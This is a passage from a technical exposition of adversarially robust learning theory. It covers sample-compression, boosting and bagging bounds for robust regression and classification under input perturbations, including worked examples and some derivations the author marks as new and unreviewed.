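This stage doesn't need an inflated sample, because the weak predictors are now robust on entire perturbation sets. For each example in S′, predictors with more than half of the weight are within η + β of the label at every perturbation, so the weighted median is too.

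The resulting predictor can miss only on training examples outside S′. Its share of misses on the training sample is therefore no larger than the smallest share of any function in H. The compression size is of order Λ·log m, and the agnostic bound gives

$$m=\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{fat}(H,c\beta)\,\mathrm{fat}^*(H,c\beta)}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac1\delta\right).$$

With this many examples, the share of misses at tolerance η + β is at most p + ε. The factor 1/ε² comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which applies because the training loss is no longer zero.

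One could also run the five-step construction directly on S′ and keep its compression scheme. But the longer route works with any realizable learner, and Montasser used it in 2026 to extend his bagging result to the agnostic case. Neither route gives a good bound on average loss when the best function's error varies from example to example. Such a bound requires a separate cutoff for each example.

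### The cost of training on every small subset

The computation can be infeasible even for a small sample. With 1,000 training examples and subsets of size 10, building the pool requires about 2.6 × 10²³ calls to robust ERM. For the binary learner with m examples, Montasser gives a count of order mᵈ calls, plus further computation of order m to a power proportional to d·d\*.

Without an adversary, the learner can boost directly on the m training examples, as Hanneke and colleagues do, and needs no pool. In each round they draw a small random subset according to the current weights, fit a function to it, and draw again if the function is not a good enough weak predictor. The expected number of fits is of order log m. Against an adversary with infinite perturbation sets, the learner needs the pool to build a finite list of representatives before boosting can start.

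If every U(x) contains at most K points, the inflated sample is finite and the learner can boost on it directly. With 1,000 training examples and 1,000 perturbations of each, the learner maintains a million weights and runs for about 920 rounds. Running robust ERM on a random draw of n perturbed inputs yields a weak predictor with probability at least 2/3, so each round takes at most 1.5 calls to robust ERM on average.

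## Handling average loss with a separate target for each example

A learner that controls how often its errors exceed one fixed cutoff η can bound the average error only loosely. Suppose the best dosing rule is exactly right under every perturbation for 90% of patients and off by 0.1 for the other 10%, so its average robust error is 0.01. If the cutoff is slightly above 0.1, the best rule's error never exceeds it, but the agnostic (η, β)-learner may return a rule that is off by 0.1 for everyone. If the cutoff is near 0, the best rule exceeds it on 10% of patients, so the learner's rule may too, and the guarantee doesn't limit how large those errors are. In both cases, and for any cutoff in between, the average error can reach 0.1, which is ten times the best rule's.

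### What a single cutoff guarantees

Let OPT be the smallest expected robust absolute error of any function in H. By Markov's inequality, the best function misses by η on a share of at most OPT/η of the examples. The agnostic learner therefore misses by η + β on a share of at most OPT/η + ε. Its errors are below η + β on the other examples and at most 1 on these, so

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{z\in U(x)}|\hat h(z)-y|\Big]\;\le\;\eta+\frac{\mathrm{OPT}}{\eta}+\beta+\varepsilon .$$

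Setting η = √OPT makes the first two terms equal, so the bound is 2√OPT plus the small terms β and ε. If OPT = 0.01, the first two terms add up to 0.2, with 0.1 from the misses and 0.1 from errors just below the cutoff.

Attias and Hanneke state the bound as √OPT + ε, but in their proof they count only the misses and omit errors below the cutoff. Because OPT is unknown in practice, they also try the cutoffs 1/m, 2/m, 4/m and so on up to 1. One of these lies between √OPT and 2√OPT, which raises the bound to at most 2.5√OPT, or 0.25 in the example. They then choose the predictor with the smallest share of misses on held-out data, counting each predictor's misses at its own cutoff. As printed, this rule favours the cutoff 1, because hardly any error is that large. Comparing average robust errors instead avoids the problem.

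A finer grid of cutoffs improves the constant. Let T(η) be the share of examples on which the best function misses by more than η, and let c be the smallest value of η + T(η). Then T(η) ≥ c − η for every η below c. The average error is the area under the curve T, so OPT ≥ c²/2 and c ≤ √(2·OPT), which is about 0.14 when OPT = 0.01. The pointwise guarantee alone does not give a bound of √OPT. Suppose the best function is exact on 86% of examples and its errors on the other 14% are spread evenly between 0 and 0.14. Then OPT is about 0.01 and √OPT is about 0.1, but the guarantee allows an average error above 0.13 at every cutoff.

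More data does not close this gap, which grows relative to OPT as OPT falls. The bound √(2·OPT) is about 14 times the best error at OPT = 0.01 and about 141 times at OPT = 0.0001.

### Why boosting the average error fails

Boosting the average error directly would avoid cutoffs, but reweighting has no effect on a predictor that is equally wrong on every example. Shifting or rescaling such a predictor helps if its predictions are always too low, for instance. But Duffy and Helmbold (2002), in *Boosting Methods for Regression*, note that for squared loss it is easy to construct cases where neither works. Here is one:

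| Example | Label | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Any shifted or rescaled version still predicts the same value for examples 1 and 2, and the best single value for the labels 0 and 0.5 is 0.25. The same is true of examples 3 and 4.

Duffy and Helmbold's own algorithms change the labels as well as the weights. In each round, the base learner fits new labels computed from the remaining errors of the combined predictor F. This is awkward under adversarial perturbation because robust ERM requires one label for all of U(x), but F takes different values across U(x), so the remaining error y − F(z) depends on z.

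An older method, AdaBoost.R, keeps the original labels but turns each regression example into infinitely many classification examples. Its measure of error changes from round to round and differs between examples, which Duffy and Helmbold observe makes it hard to tell whether a given base learner suits the method. Attias and Hanneke add that its requirement on weak predictors is so strong that, for some classes, no suitable ones can be expected to exist.

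With a fixed cutoff, counting hits and misses solved the reweighting problem, and *Optimal Learners for Realizable Regression* (2023) defines a weak learner in the same way. For average loss, Attias and Hanneke instead measure each error against that of a target function h\*. Their weak learner f satisfies

$$\Pr\big[\,|f(x)-y|>|h^*(x)-y|+\zeta\,\big]\;\le\;\tfrac12-\xi$$

for some slack ζ and advantage ξ. A large error counts as a hit if h\* does about as badly on the same example.

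### Taking the cutoffs from robust ERM

The learner first runs robust ERM for the ℓp loss on the whole training sample. Call the result h\*, and let each training example's cutoff be the robust error of h\* on it:

$$\psi(x,y)=\sup_{z\in U(x)}|h^*(z)-y| .$$

The learner then builds an ensemble whose robust error is at most ψ(x, y) + ε on every training example. For p = 1, its average training loss is at most ε above that of h\*, which has the smallest average training loss in H. In the opening example, the cutoffs ψ(x, y) would be about 0 for most patients and 0.1 for the rest, so the ensemble's average loss would be at most about 0.01 + ε.

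The cutoffs depend on p. In the earlier example, patients of 70 and 71.5 kg need doses of 0.5 and 0.7, and the adversary can change both records to 71 kg. A rule that returns v at 71 kg has errors of at least v − 0.5 and 0.7 − v. These add up to 0.2 for every v between 0.5 and 0.7, so for p = 1 robust ERM might produce the cutoffs 0.1 and 0.1, or 0 and 0.2. For p = 2, equal errors are better because their average square is 0.01, compared with 0.02 for errors of 0 and 0.2.

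The learner uses only the training errors of h\*, so it can rely on h\* even though robust ERM can do badly on new examples. In the example with functions of bounded variation, h\* may fail on every unseen input, but its training errors are all zero, and zero is the right target for the ensemble. The ensemble's performance on new examples follows from sample compression, as in the fixed-cutoff case.

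The construction is otherwise similar to the one for a fixed η. To build the pool, the learner runs robust ERM on small subsets of the training examples, where each example has its own cutoff. Some function always meets all these cutoffs, because h\* does. The compression scheme must store the cutoffs along with the examples, so the learner first rounds the cutoffs to multiples of ε. Each rounded cutoff takes about log₂(1/ε) bits to store, or seven bits for ε = 0.01.

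The finite set of representatives must be chosen more carefully than before. All perturbations of an example share the cutoff ψ(x, y), but the error of h\* at a particular perturbation z may be much smaller than this cutoff. Attias and Hanneke match perturbed inputs whose errors are close for h\* and every pool function, and their proof treats the cutoff at z as equal to the error of h\* at z. This matching could let a representative from an example with cutoff 1 stand for a perturbation of an example with cutoff 0. Any prediction would count as a hit at that representative, so boosting would not control the error at the perturbation. The learner can prevent this by grouping the examples by rounded cutoff and choosing representatives separately within each group. There are about 1/ε groups, which adds only about log(1/ε) to the logarithm of the number of representatives.

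### Interpolation with changing cutoffs

The pool must contain a weak predictor for every weighting of the representatives. For a fixed cutoff, this followed from Anthony and Bartlett's interpolation theorem, which Attias and Hanneke extend to cutoffs that vary between examples. Let ψ be any function from examples to [0,1], and draw as many random examples as the original theorem needs, which is of order fat(H, β/8)/α up to logarithmic factors. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in H that satisfies |f(x) − y| ≤ ψ(x, y) + β on all of these examples also satisfies |f(x) − y| ≤ ψ(x, y) + 2β on at least a 1 − α fraction of the distribution.

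The proof reduces this to the theorem with a fixed cutoff. For each f, define the excess error

$$e_f(x,y)=\max\{\,|f(x)-y|-\psi(x,y),\;0\,\}.$$

The claim is that if e_f is at most β on the sample, then it is at most 2β on most of the distribution. This is Anthony and Bartlett's theorem applied to the functions e_f, with target 0 and cutoff β. The remaining step is to show that the dimension of these functions is no larger than that of the class they come from.

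Subtracting ψ does not change the dimension, because it shifts the reference value at each example by the same amount for every f. Truncating at zero cannot increase the dimension. Suppose the truncated functions shatter some examples at scale γ, and let r be the reference value at one of them. A low value at that example is at most r − γ and at least 0, so r ≥ γ. A high value is then at least r + γ ≥ 2γ > 0, so truncation did not change it. The untruncated functions therefore shatter the same examples.

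This argument compares e_f with the absolute error |f(x) − y|, but the theorem uses the dimension of H itself, and taking absolute values can increase the dimension. Four functions on two inputs, both with label 0.5, are enough to show it:

| | Value at x₁ | Value at x₂ | Error at x₁ | Error at x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| f₂ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| f₃ | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |
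| f₄ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The errors shatter both inputs at γ = 0.2, with reference value 0.2. The functions themselves do not shatter them at this scale, because that would require two of the four values at x₁ to be at least 0.4 above the other two, and the middle two values are both 0.5.

The theorem still holds because its proof needs only a finite cover. If f and g differ by at most t at an input, their excess errors there also differ by at most t, because taking absolute values, subtracting ψ and truncating never increase a difference. A cover of H on the sampled inputs therefore also covers the excess errors, and the comparison with an imaginary second sample works as before. At worst, the constant 8 in β/8 changes.

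The theorem also requires ψ to be fixed before the draw. The learner meets this requirement even though it computes ψ from the training sample, because it applies the theorem to draws from a weighted distribution over the representatives, and ψ is fixed before those draws.

### The median of weak predictors

A weak predictor only has to meet the cutoffs on 2/3 of the weight, so α = 1/3 is enough. For absolute error, each predictor then needs about fat(H, cε) training examples. Median boosting and random thinning work as they do for a fixed cutoff and leave about fat\*(H, cε) predictors, whose median meets every cutoff up to a multiple of ε.

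For other values of p, a p-th power changes at most p times as fast as the error itself, so the errors must be accurate to within ε/p. The compression size is the product of the two dimensions at scale cε/p, up to logarithmic factors. The agnostic compression bound divides this by ε², which gives a sample size of

$$m=\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{fat}(H,c\varepsilon/p)\,\mathrm{fat}^*(H,c\varepsilon/p)}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac1{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac1\delta\right).$$

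This bound has the same form as the agnostic bound for (η, β)-regression. There, the scale β does not depend on ε, so halving ε makes the bound about four times larger. For average loss, halving ε also halves the scale, which may increase both dimensions.

If the adversary does nothing, the construction gives an approximate agnostic compression scheme for ordinary regression. Earlier compression schemes for general real-valued classes covered only the realizable setting. *Agnostic Sample Compression Schemes for Regression* (Attias, Hanneke and colleagues, 2024) studies this case separately. The size of its general scheme does not depend on the number of training examples but is exponential in the fat-shattering dimension.

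Exact schemes are much rarer. Hanneke and colleagues showed that linear regression with an intercept on n coordinates has an exact scheme of size n + 1 for absolute error, because some best-fitting function passes through n + 1 of the data points and those points determine it. If the loss is the largest error on the sample, n + 2 examples suffice. The impossibility for squared loss extends to every power p strictly between 1 and infinity.

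### The average of strong predictors

The ensemble can also predict with the average of its members, but then weak predictors do not suffice, because even a small minority of bad predictions shifts the average. If 2% of the predictors are too high by 1 at some perturbed input and the rest are exactly right, the average is off by 0.02. The share of bad predictors at every perturbed input must therefore be of order ε.

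Attias and Hanneke obtain this with strong predictors, which meet the cutoffs on at least a 1 − ε share of the weight. The interpolation theorem with α = ε provides these predictors, but each one needs about fat(H, cε/p)/ε training examples instead of fat(H, cε/p). A multiplicative weights algorithm, which is related to boosting, then lowers the weight of each representative whose cutoff the current predictor meets.

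With few bad predictors at each input, the average loss of the T predictors is at most ψ(x, y)ᵖ plus a multiple of ε. The learner needs a bound on the loss of the average prediction instead, and this follows from convexity:

$$\Big|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T h_t(z)-y\Big|^p\;\le\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T|h_t(z)-y|^p\qquad(p\ge1).$$

The inequality fails for a non-convex loss such as the square root of the error. If the label is 0 and the predictions are 0 and 1, the average loss is 0.5, but the average prediction, 0.5, has a loss of about 0.71.

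The theorem for the average is

$$m=\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{fat}^3(H,c\varepsilon/p)\,\mathrm{fat}^*(H,c\varepsilon/p)}{\varepsilon^5}+\frac1{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac1\delta\right).$$

The powers come from the compression size. Let s ≈ fat/ε be the number of examples behind each predictor. The pool has about (m/s)ˢ functions, so the logarithm of its size is about s. The covering bound squares this logarithm and multiplies it by fat\*, so the logarithm of the number of representatives is about fat\*·s². Attias and Hanneke run the algorithm for about fat\*·s² rounds. Each round uses s examples, so the compression size is about fat\*·s³, or fat³·fat\*/ε³. The remaining factor of 1/ε² comes from the compression bound.

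That is too few rounds. After T rounds on M representatives, the standard analysis bounds the misses at any one representative by about 2εT + ln M, or a fraction 2ε + (ln M)/T of the rounds. For this fraction to be of order ε, T must be about (ln M)/ε. With M = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, that is about 690 rounds instead of 7. The extra factor of 1/ε would raise the sample size to order 1/ε⁶.

Thinning, which Attias and Hanneke use only for the median, also solves this problem. The learner draws about fat\*/ε² predictors at random from the ensemble and averages them. By uniform convergence in the dual class, some draw gives an average within ε of the full ensemble's average at every input. The number drawn does not depend on the number of rounds, and the compression size falls to about fat·fat\*/ε³. For fixed p, the sample size is then of order fat·fat\*/ε⁵, which is within the stated bound and has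 fat to the first power instead of the third.

### Proper learning of convex classes

Using the average takes more data than using the median. But if H is convex, the average belongs to H, so the learner is proper, whereas the median can still lie outside H. Convex classes include the 1-Lipschitz functions, the nondecreasing functions, the functions of bounded variation and the linear functions with weights in the unit ball. The bit-string class is not convex, and no proper learner exists for it.

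Robust ERM can fail on the class of functions of bounded variation, but a convex class like this one can still be properly learnable. For example, averaging 50 functions that each have a single dip of depth 1/2, all at different points, gives a function with 50 dips of depth 0.01. The rises and falls of this average still add up to at most 1, so it belongs to the class, and its error is at most 0.01 everywhere. A learner can therefore output a predictor of bounded variation, but it has to combine several robust ERM solutions to do so.

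If H is not convex, the learner can work with its convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of functions in H. The hull also has finite fat-shattering dimension at every scale. A weighted average cannot correlate with random signs more than the best of its members does, so the hull has the same Rademacher complexity as H. A class that shatters m inputs at scale γ has Rademacher complexity at least γ on them, because for every pattern of signs some function in the class is at least γ above the reference value where the sign is positive and at least γ below it where the sign is negative. If H has VC dimension d, its complexity on m inputs is at most of order √(d/m), so the hull's fat-shattering dimension at scale γ is at most of order d/γ². The learned average then competes with the best function in the hull, which is at least as good as the best in H.

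### How the bounds grow as ε shrinks

The theorems leave c and the constant in front unspecified, so they give growth rates, not sample sizes. The table below shows these rates for fixed p, without logarithmic factors.

| Class | fat at scale ε | fat\* at scale ε | Median | Average, as published | Robust ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Lipschitz on [0,1] | 1/ε | log(1/ε) | ε⁻³ | ε⁻⁸ | ε⁻³ for every U |
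| Bounded variation on [0,1] | 1/ε | log(1/ε) | ε⁻³ | ε⁻⁸ | can fail |
| Linear, unlimited coordinates | 1/ε² | 1/ε² | ε⁻⁶ | ε⁻¹³ | ε⁻² for norm-bounded attacks |

For the Lipschitz class, the median bound grows as ε⁻³, with a factor of 1/ε from the dimension and 1/ε² from the compression bound. The bound for the average grows as ε⁻⁸, with a factor of ε⁻³ from the cube of the dimension and ε⁻⁵ from the denominator. Halving ε therefore multiplies the sample size by 8 for the median and by 256 for the average. Thinning before averaging reduces the rate for the average to ε⁻⁶ and the multiplier to 64.

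Robust ERM is a better choice for this class than either ensemble. With the sup-norm cover from earlier, it also has the rate ε⁻³, is proper, and has explicit constants. Halving ε from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the earlier figure of 77,000 examples to about 590,000. On the cube [0,1]ⁿ, the cover and the median both give about ε⁻⁽ⁿ⁺²⁾, while the published bound for the average gives ε⁻⁽³ⁿ⁺⁵⁾. For n = 2, halving ε multiplies the number of examples by about 16 for the cover and the median, and by 2,048 under the published bound for the average.

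Functions of bounded variation have the same rates for the two ensembles, but the general theorem is useful for this class. It contains the nondecreasing functions, so it has no finite cover over the whole domain either, and robust ERM can fail.

For linear predictors and an adversary that adds a vector of bounded norm, the earlier bound of 2/√m for robust ERM with absolute error is better suited than the general theorem. It gives an accuracy of ε, on average over samples, with 4/ε² examples, which is 400 for ε = 0.1 and 1,600 for ε = 0.05. Halving ε therefore multiplies this bound on the number of examples by 4, while it multiplies the median bound by 64 and the published bound for the average by 8,192.

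For other perturbation maps that bound no longer applies, but with n coordinates the class still has a finite cover. Weight vectors within t of each other give predictions within t at every input in the unit ball, and at most (1 + 2/t)ⁿ weight vectors cover all the others. With predictions rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, robust ERM then succeeds for every U with

$$m\;\ge\;\frac8{\varepsilon^2}\left(n\ln\Big(1+\frac{16}{\varepsilon}\Big)+\ln\frac2\delta\right)$$

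examples. For n = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this is about 45,000. Up to logarithms the bound grows like n/ε², so the median's rate of ε⁻⁶ is better only when n is larger than about ε⁻⁴.

With unlimited coordinates, robust ERM can fail even on linear predictors. In one example, the N inputs are perpendicular unit vectors, all with label 0. For each set b of inputs, the adversary can replace any input in b with another unit vector e_b, which is perpendicular to all the others. After seeing half of the inputs, robust ERM may return the weight vector e_b, where b is the set of unseen inputs. This predictor has zero training error, but the adversary can cause an error of 1 on every unseen input. Averaging 50 such weight vectors for different sets b reduces the error to 1/50, and the average is still a linear predictor with weights in the unit ball.

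## Removing the dual dimension by bagging

All the ensemble bounds so far contain the dual dimension (d\* for two-valued functions) as a factor, because sample compression counts the training examples used to train every member of the final vote or median. Two papers from 2026 remove this factor with bagging, which trains predictors on many random subsamples and combines them by a vote. They bound the error of the vote directly, without counting the examples needed to rebuild it.

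In August, Montasser proved that on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough for robust classification in the realizable setting. In September, Hanneke and Shaeiri independently gave a shorter proof in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, and also proved a bound of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic setting. When U(x) contains only x, robust learning is ordinary learning, and the known lower bounds for ordinary learning match both rates. So no guarantee that holds for every U can improve on either rate by more than a constant factor.

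### Why a vote succeeds where one function fails

Suppose the bit-string class has six inputs and the training sample contains x₁, x₂ and x₃. Robust ERM may return the function with string 001111 when trained on the subset {x₁, x₂}, and the function with string 111111 when trained on the empty subset. The functions from all eight subsets fail on x₄, x₅ and x₆, but at different private points, so their majority vote is right everywhere.

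Montasser turns this observation into a general argument. Suppose the adversary had to choose one perturbation φ(x) for each input x before the learner drew its sample. Robust ERM fits φ(x) for every training input x, so this would be ordinary learning on altered inputs, and the usual bounds for a class of VC dimension d would apply. But a real adversary can choose the perturbation after seeing the learned function, to fool it. That choice depends on the training sample, so the usual bounds no longer apply.

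Against a vote over all possible training samples, waiting gains the adversary nothing. The best perturbation of x is the one at which the largest share of the functions is wrong, and this share depends only on the distribution and the learning rule. The adversary may as well fix φ in advance. In symbols, with f_S the function that robust ERM returns on a random sample S of size n, the ordinary theory controls

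$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\ \sup_{z\in U(x)}\ \Pr_S\big[f_S(z)\ne y\big],$$

which is of order d/n up to logarithms. It does not control the expected robust error of a single f_S, which has the supremum inside the probability and can stay above a constant for every n.

A learner has only one sample, so it cannot take a vote over all possible samples. Montasser's algorithm uses bootstrap samples instead. It picks a length t between n/4 and n − 1 at random, draws t examples with replacement from the first t training examples, and runs robust ERM on them. It repeats this on the order of d\* + log(1/δ) times and returns the majority vote.

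The same result improves the bound for a relaxed version of the problem, in which the learner competes only with functions that are robust on slightly larger balls than the adversary can use. Unlike the best earlier bound, the new one does not grow with the number of input coordinates.

### Counting leave-one-out errors

Hanneke and Shaeiri choose the subsamples differently. They run robust ERM on every subset A of the m training examples to get a predictor h_A, then predict at z by majority vote over all 2ᵐ values h_A(z). Picking one of these subsets uniformly at random is the same as keeping each example independently with probability 1/2, and they call the method binomial bagging.

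For each example i, the proof forms the vote from the other m − 1 examples and tests it on example i and all its perturbations. Let q be the number of examples on which this test fails. Each deleted example is a fresh test case for a learner with m − 1 training examples, so that learner's expected robust error is the expected value of q/m. It is therefore enough to show that q is at most 60d on every realizable sample.

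For each of the q failures, fix a witness: a perturbation zᵢ in U(xᵢ) at which the vote without example i is wrong.

Half of all subsets omit example i. The vote over these subsets is wrong at zᵢ, so at least half of them give a function that is wrong there. That is at least a quarter of all subsets. This holds for each of the q witnesses, so, averaged over all subsets A, the number of witnesses at which h_A is wrong is at least q/4.

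Let s be the share of subsets whose functions are wrong at q/5 witnesses or more. These functions are wrong at no more than q witnesses and the others at fewer than q/5, so

$$\frac q4\;\le\; s\,q+(1-s)\,\frac q5 ,$$

which gives s ≥ 1/16.

**There are few error patterns.** The error pattern of a function in H is the set of witnesses at which it is wrong. Let M be the number of patterns that occur. The q witnesses and their labels are fixed, so Sauer's lemma gives M ≤ (eq/d)ᵈ when q ≥ d. At least 2ᵐ/16 subsets produce a pattern with q/5 or more errors, so some such pattern comes from at least 2ᵐ/(16M) subsets.

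**Each error forces an omission.** If A contains example i, then h_A is right at every perturbation of xᵢ, including zᵢ. So if h_A is wrong at zᵢ, A must omit example i. All the subsets that produce the chosen pattern must omit the same q/5 or more examples, and at most 2^(m−q/5) subsets do that. Comparing the two counts gives

$$\frac{2^m}{16M}\;\le\;2^{\,m-q/5},\qquad\text{so}\qquad 2^{q/5}\;\le\;16M\;\le\;16\Big(\frac{eq}{d}\Big)^{d}.$$

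The left side grows exponentially in q, while the right side grows only like a power of q. At q = 60d, the left side is 4,096ᵈ, which already exceeds the right side of about 16 × 163ᵈ, so q is below 60d. For d = 1, M is at most q + 1, and the inequality gives q ≤ 48.

With d = 10, a vote trained on 12,000 examples thus has an expected robust error of at most 5%, against any perturbation map.

The argument works because the witnesses depend on the vote but not on the individual subset A, so H only has to be examined at q fixed points. If each h_A were tested at its own worst perturbation, M would have to count patterns of robust losses. In the bit-string class all 2^q such patterns can occur, and the resulting inequality, 2^(q/5) ≤ 16 × 2^q, holds for every q and so gives no bound on it.

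### High probability and the agnostic setting

To get a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ, the learner forms a separate vote from the first t training examples for each t between m/4 and m − 1. An argument by Aden-Ali and colleagues (2023) bounds the average robust error of these votes by a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/m. The argument applies because the leave-one-out bound holds for every sample and the loss lies between 0 and 1. The learner returns the majority of the votes. If this majority is wrong at some perturbation, at least half of the votes are wrong there, so the majority's robust error is at most twice the average.

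In the agnostic setting, robust ERM may get some retained examples wrong, so an error no longer proves that the example was omitted. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead compare the errors on retained and omitted examples. Let r be the smallest number of robust errors that any function in H makes on the whole sample, and take a function that makes r errors. A random subset contains each of these errors with probability 1/2, and robust ERM does at least as well on the subset as this function, so it makes at most r/2 errors on retained examples on average. The number of errors at omitted witnesses minus the number at retained witnesses is a sum with random signs, so its expectation is at most of order √(dm) by the standard Rademacher bound for a class of VC dimension d. These two bounds together imply that the shares of wrong votes at the m witnesses add up to at most r plus a term of order √(dm).

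This controls the average share of wrong votes, but the error of a majority vote can be twice that share. If the average share is 0.1, half of the votes could be wrong on 20% of the examples. The learner therefore also chooses a threshold, the share of votes for label 1 that it requires to predict 1. A threshold drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 fails on an example with probability equal to the worst share of wrong votes over U(x). Some threshold therefore has an error no larger than the average share, and a held-out third of the sample is enough to find one that is nearly as good.

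A more careful version of this argument bounds the robust error of the learned classifier by

$$R^*+C\left(\sqrt{\frac{R^*\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{m}}+\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{m}\right),$$

where R\* is the best robust error in H and C is a universal constant. The bound moves smoothly between the two settings. For d = 10, δ = 0.01 and 100,000 examples, the term in parentheses is about 0.00015 if R\* = 0, 0.0014 if R\* = 0.01 and 0.006 if R\* = 0.25. Montasser's agnostic bound, which goes through the reduction to the realizable setting, has an extra factor of log² m under the square root.

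Bagging also gives a proper learner for some classes. The projection number of H is the smallest k ≥ 2 such that, for any finite collection of functions in H, some function in H agrees with their majority wherever fewer than a 1/k fraction of them disagree with it. For thresholds k is 2, because the majority of several thresholds is a threshold. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that on the order of (k·d·log k + log(1/δ))/ε examples suffice for proper robust learning in the realizable setting. The combined class on which every proper learner fails has an infinite projection number, because a vote of many of its functions from one block is nearly unanimous everywhere, but no function in the class agrees with that vote on the whole block.

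### How many times the learner must run robust ERM

Computing a vote over all 2ᵐ subsets is infeasible, but by the earlier thinning argument, a random choice of order d\* subsets gives nearly the same vote shares at every input. The dual dimension therefore still determines how many functions the learner must fit, but no longer how many examples it needs. The fits can run in parallel, whereas each round of boosting depends on the one before. For d = 10, d\* is at most 2,047, so bagging needs at most a few thousand fits, up to a constant factor, while the 2019 learner could need more than 10²³ fits.

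Montasser proves that this number cannot be much smaller in general. For every d and every sample size, there are classes with VC dimension d and d\* = 2ᵈ⁺¹ − 1 on which any learner that makes at most d\* − 1 calls to robust ERM can have robust error above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3. The learner may evaluate the returned functions anywhere and combine them in any way, but it has no other access to the class.

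The case d = 1, where d\* = 3, shows the idea. Suppose two calls have returned f₁ and f₂, and the correct function is one of the many others in the class. The construction contains two inputs u and v with these values:

| | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | −1 | −1 |
| f₂ | 1 | 1 |
| Every other function | 1 | −1 |

The correct labels are 1 at u and −1 at v, but f₁ and f₂ do not distinguish the two inputs. The class repeats this arrangement on many blocks of inputs and shuffles the inputs of each block at random. On a block without training examples, the training data do not show which input is u, so the learner can only guess. Adding a third function f₃ would make the majority vote correct, with two votes to one for 1 at u and two to one for −1 at v.

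In ordinary classification, a majority vote of three ERM functions is known to achieve the optimal rate. The dependence on d\* is therefore due to robustness, and it requires more computation but not more data.

### A median in place of the vote

No published work seems to extend these results to real-valued functions. The derivation below is new, and nobody has reviewed it. It starts with realizable (η, β)-regression, where some function in H is robustly within η of every label.

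The learner runs robust ERM with cutoff η on every subset A of the training sample to get a predictor h_A. Each h_A is within η of the label at every perturbation of every example in A. On input z, the learner predicts the median of the values h_A(z), taking the lower of the two middle values.

Let q now be the number of examples i for which the median formed without example i misses, meaning that its worst error over U(xᵢ) is at least η + β. This worst error is a supremum that a single perturbation might not attain, so for each such i, choose a witness zᵢ in U(xᵢ) at which the median is off by more than η + 2β/3.

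If the median is too high by this amount, so are at least half of the values it is taken over, and likewise if it is too low. At least a quarter of all subsets A therefore give an h_A that is off by more than η + 2β/3 at zᵢ. As before, at least 1/16 of all subsets give an h_A that is this far off at q/5 or more witnesses.

The proof again uses a finite cover instead of Sauer's lemma. Let N be the number of representatives needed to cover H to within β/3 at all q witnesses, and assign each h_A to a representative. Then at least 2ᵐ/(16N) of the subsets with many errors have the same representative g.

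Take one of these subsets. At q/5 or more witnesses its function is off by more than η + 2β/3, so g is off by more than η + β/3. Every other function assigned to g is then off by more than η at the same witnesses. But a function trained on example i is within η of the label at zᵢ. All the subsets assigned to g must therefore omit the same q/5 or more examples, and

$$2^{q/5}\;\le\;16\,N .$$

For nondecreasing functions and β = 0.1, the cover must have an accuracy of 1/30, so 15 levels are enough. There are C(q + 14, 14) nondecreasing sequences of length q on 15 levels, and the inequality gives q ≤ 458. With about 9,200 training examples, the expected share of misses is at most 5% for every η and every perturbation map.

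In general, the covering bound of Rudelson and Vershynin bounds log N by a quantity of order fat(H, cβ), times logarithms of q and 1/β. This quantity depends on q only through logarithms, so q is at most of order fat(H, cβ), up to factors logarithmic in 1/β.

Conflicting labels cause no difficulty here, because the cover concerns only the functions' values and each witness keeps the label of its own example. The learner also doesn't need an inflated sample, because the proof uses one perturbation per failed example.

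#### Removing the logarithm

The logarithmic factor in 1/β comes from a cover that is accurate at every witness, and a different last step avoids it. This step keeps the larger of two groups of witnesses, those at which the median is too high and those at which it is too low. Suppose the median is too high at the remaining witnesses. Each of them gets a score cᵢ(h) that is 0 if h(zᵢ) ≤ yᵢ + η, is 1 if h(zᵢ) ≥ yᵢ + η + 2β/3, and rises linearly in between.

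If A contains example i, the score of h_A at zᵢ is 0. If A omits it, the score is 1 at least half the time. So the average score is 0 over the retained witnesses, but at least 1/4 in expectation over all of them. Since the retained witnesses are a random half of the total, uniform convergence of the scores at these fixed points rules out such a large gap unless there are few witnesses.

A bound on q follows from a theorem that Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2026) proved in October for learning without an adversary, in *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale*. If a class of bounded functions has dimension D = fat(F, γ/2), a sample of order (D + log(1/δ))/ε² brings sample averages within γ + ε of their expectations for all functions at once. Earlier results had either extra logarithms in the sample size or a multiple of γ in the error. Here a constant accuracy such as 1/8 is enough, so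 we can set γ = ε = 1/16, which means measuring the dimension of the scores at scale 1/32. The scores stretch a difference of 2β/3 to 1, so this corresponds to scale β/48 for H. Therefore q is at most a constant times fat(H, β/48), if that dimension is at least 1.

#### The resulting sample size

The step from expected error to high probability carries over. The learner forms a median from the first t examples for each t between m/4 and m − 1 and returns the median of these medians. If it misses on an example, at least half of them miss too. This gives

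$$m=O\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{fat}(H,c\beta)+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

for realizable (η, β)-regression, where Attias and Hanneke have the product fat(H, cβ)·fat\*(H, cβ) in the numerator, with further logarithms. Used as the weak learner in their reduction, the bagged median gives about fat(H, cβ)/ε² in the agnostic setting, up to logarithms.

As in the binary case, a random sample of the subsets can replace the full collection, and the dual dimension then determines the number of fits. Montasser's lower bound on that number also applies here when η + β is at most 1/2, because a prediction less than 1/2 away from a label of 0 or 1 rounds to that label.

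### Average loss

For the ℓp loss, bagging can supply the weak predictors and boosting can combine them. The argument below is a sketch, and it too is unreviewed.

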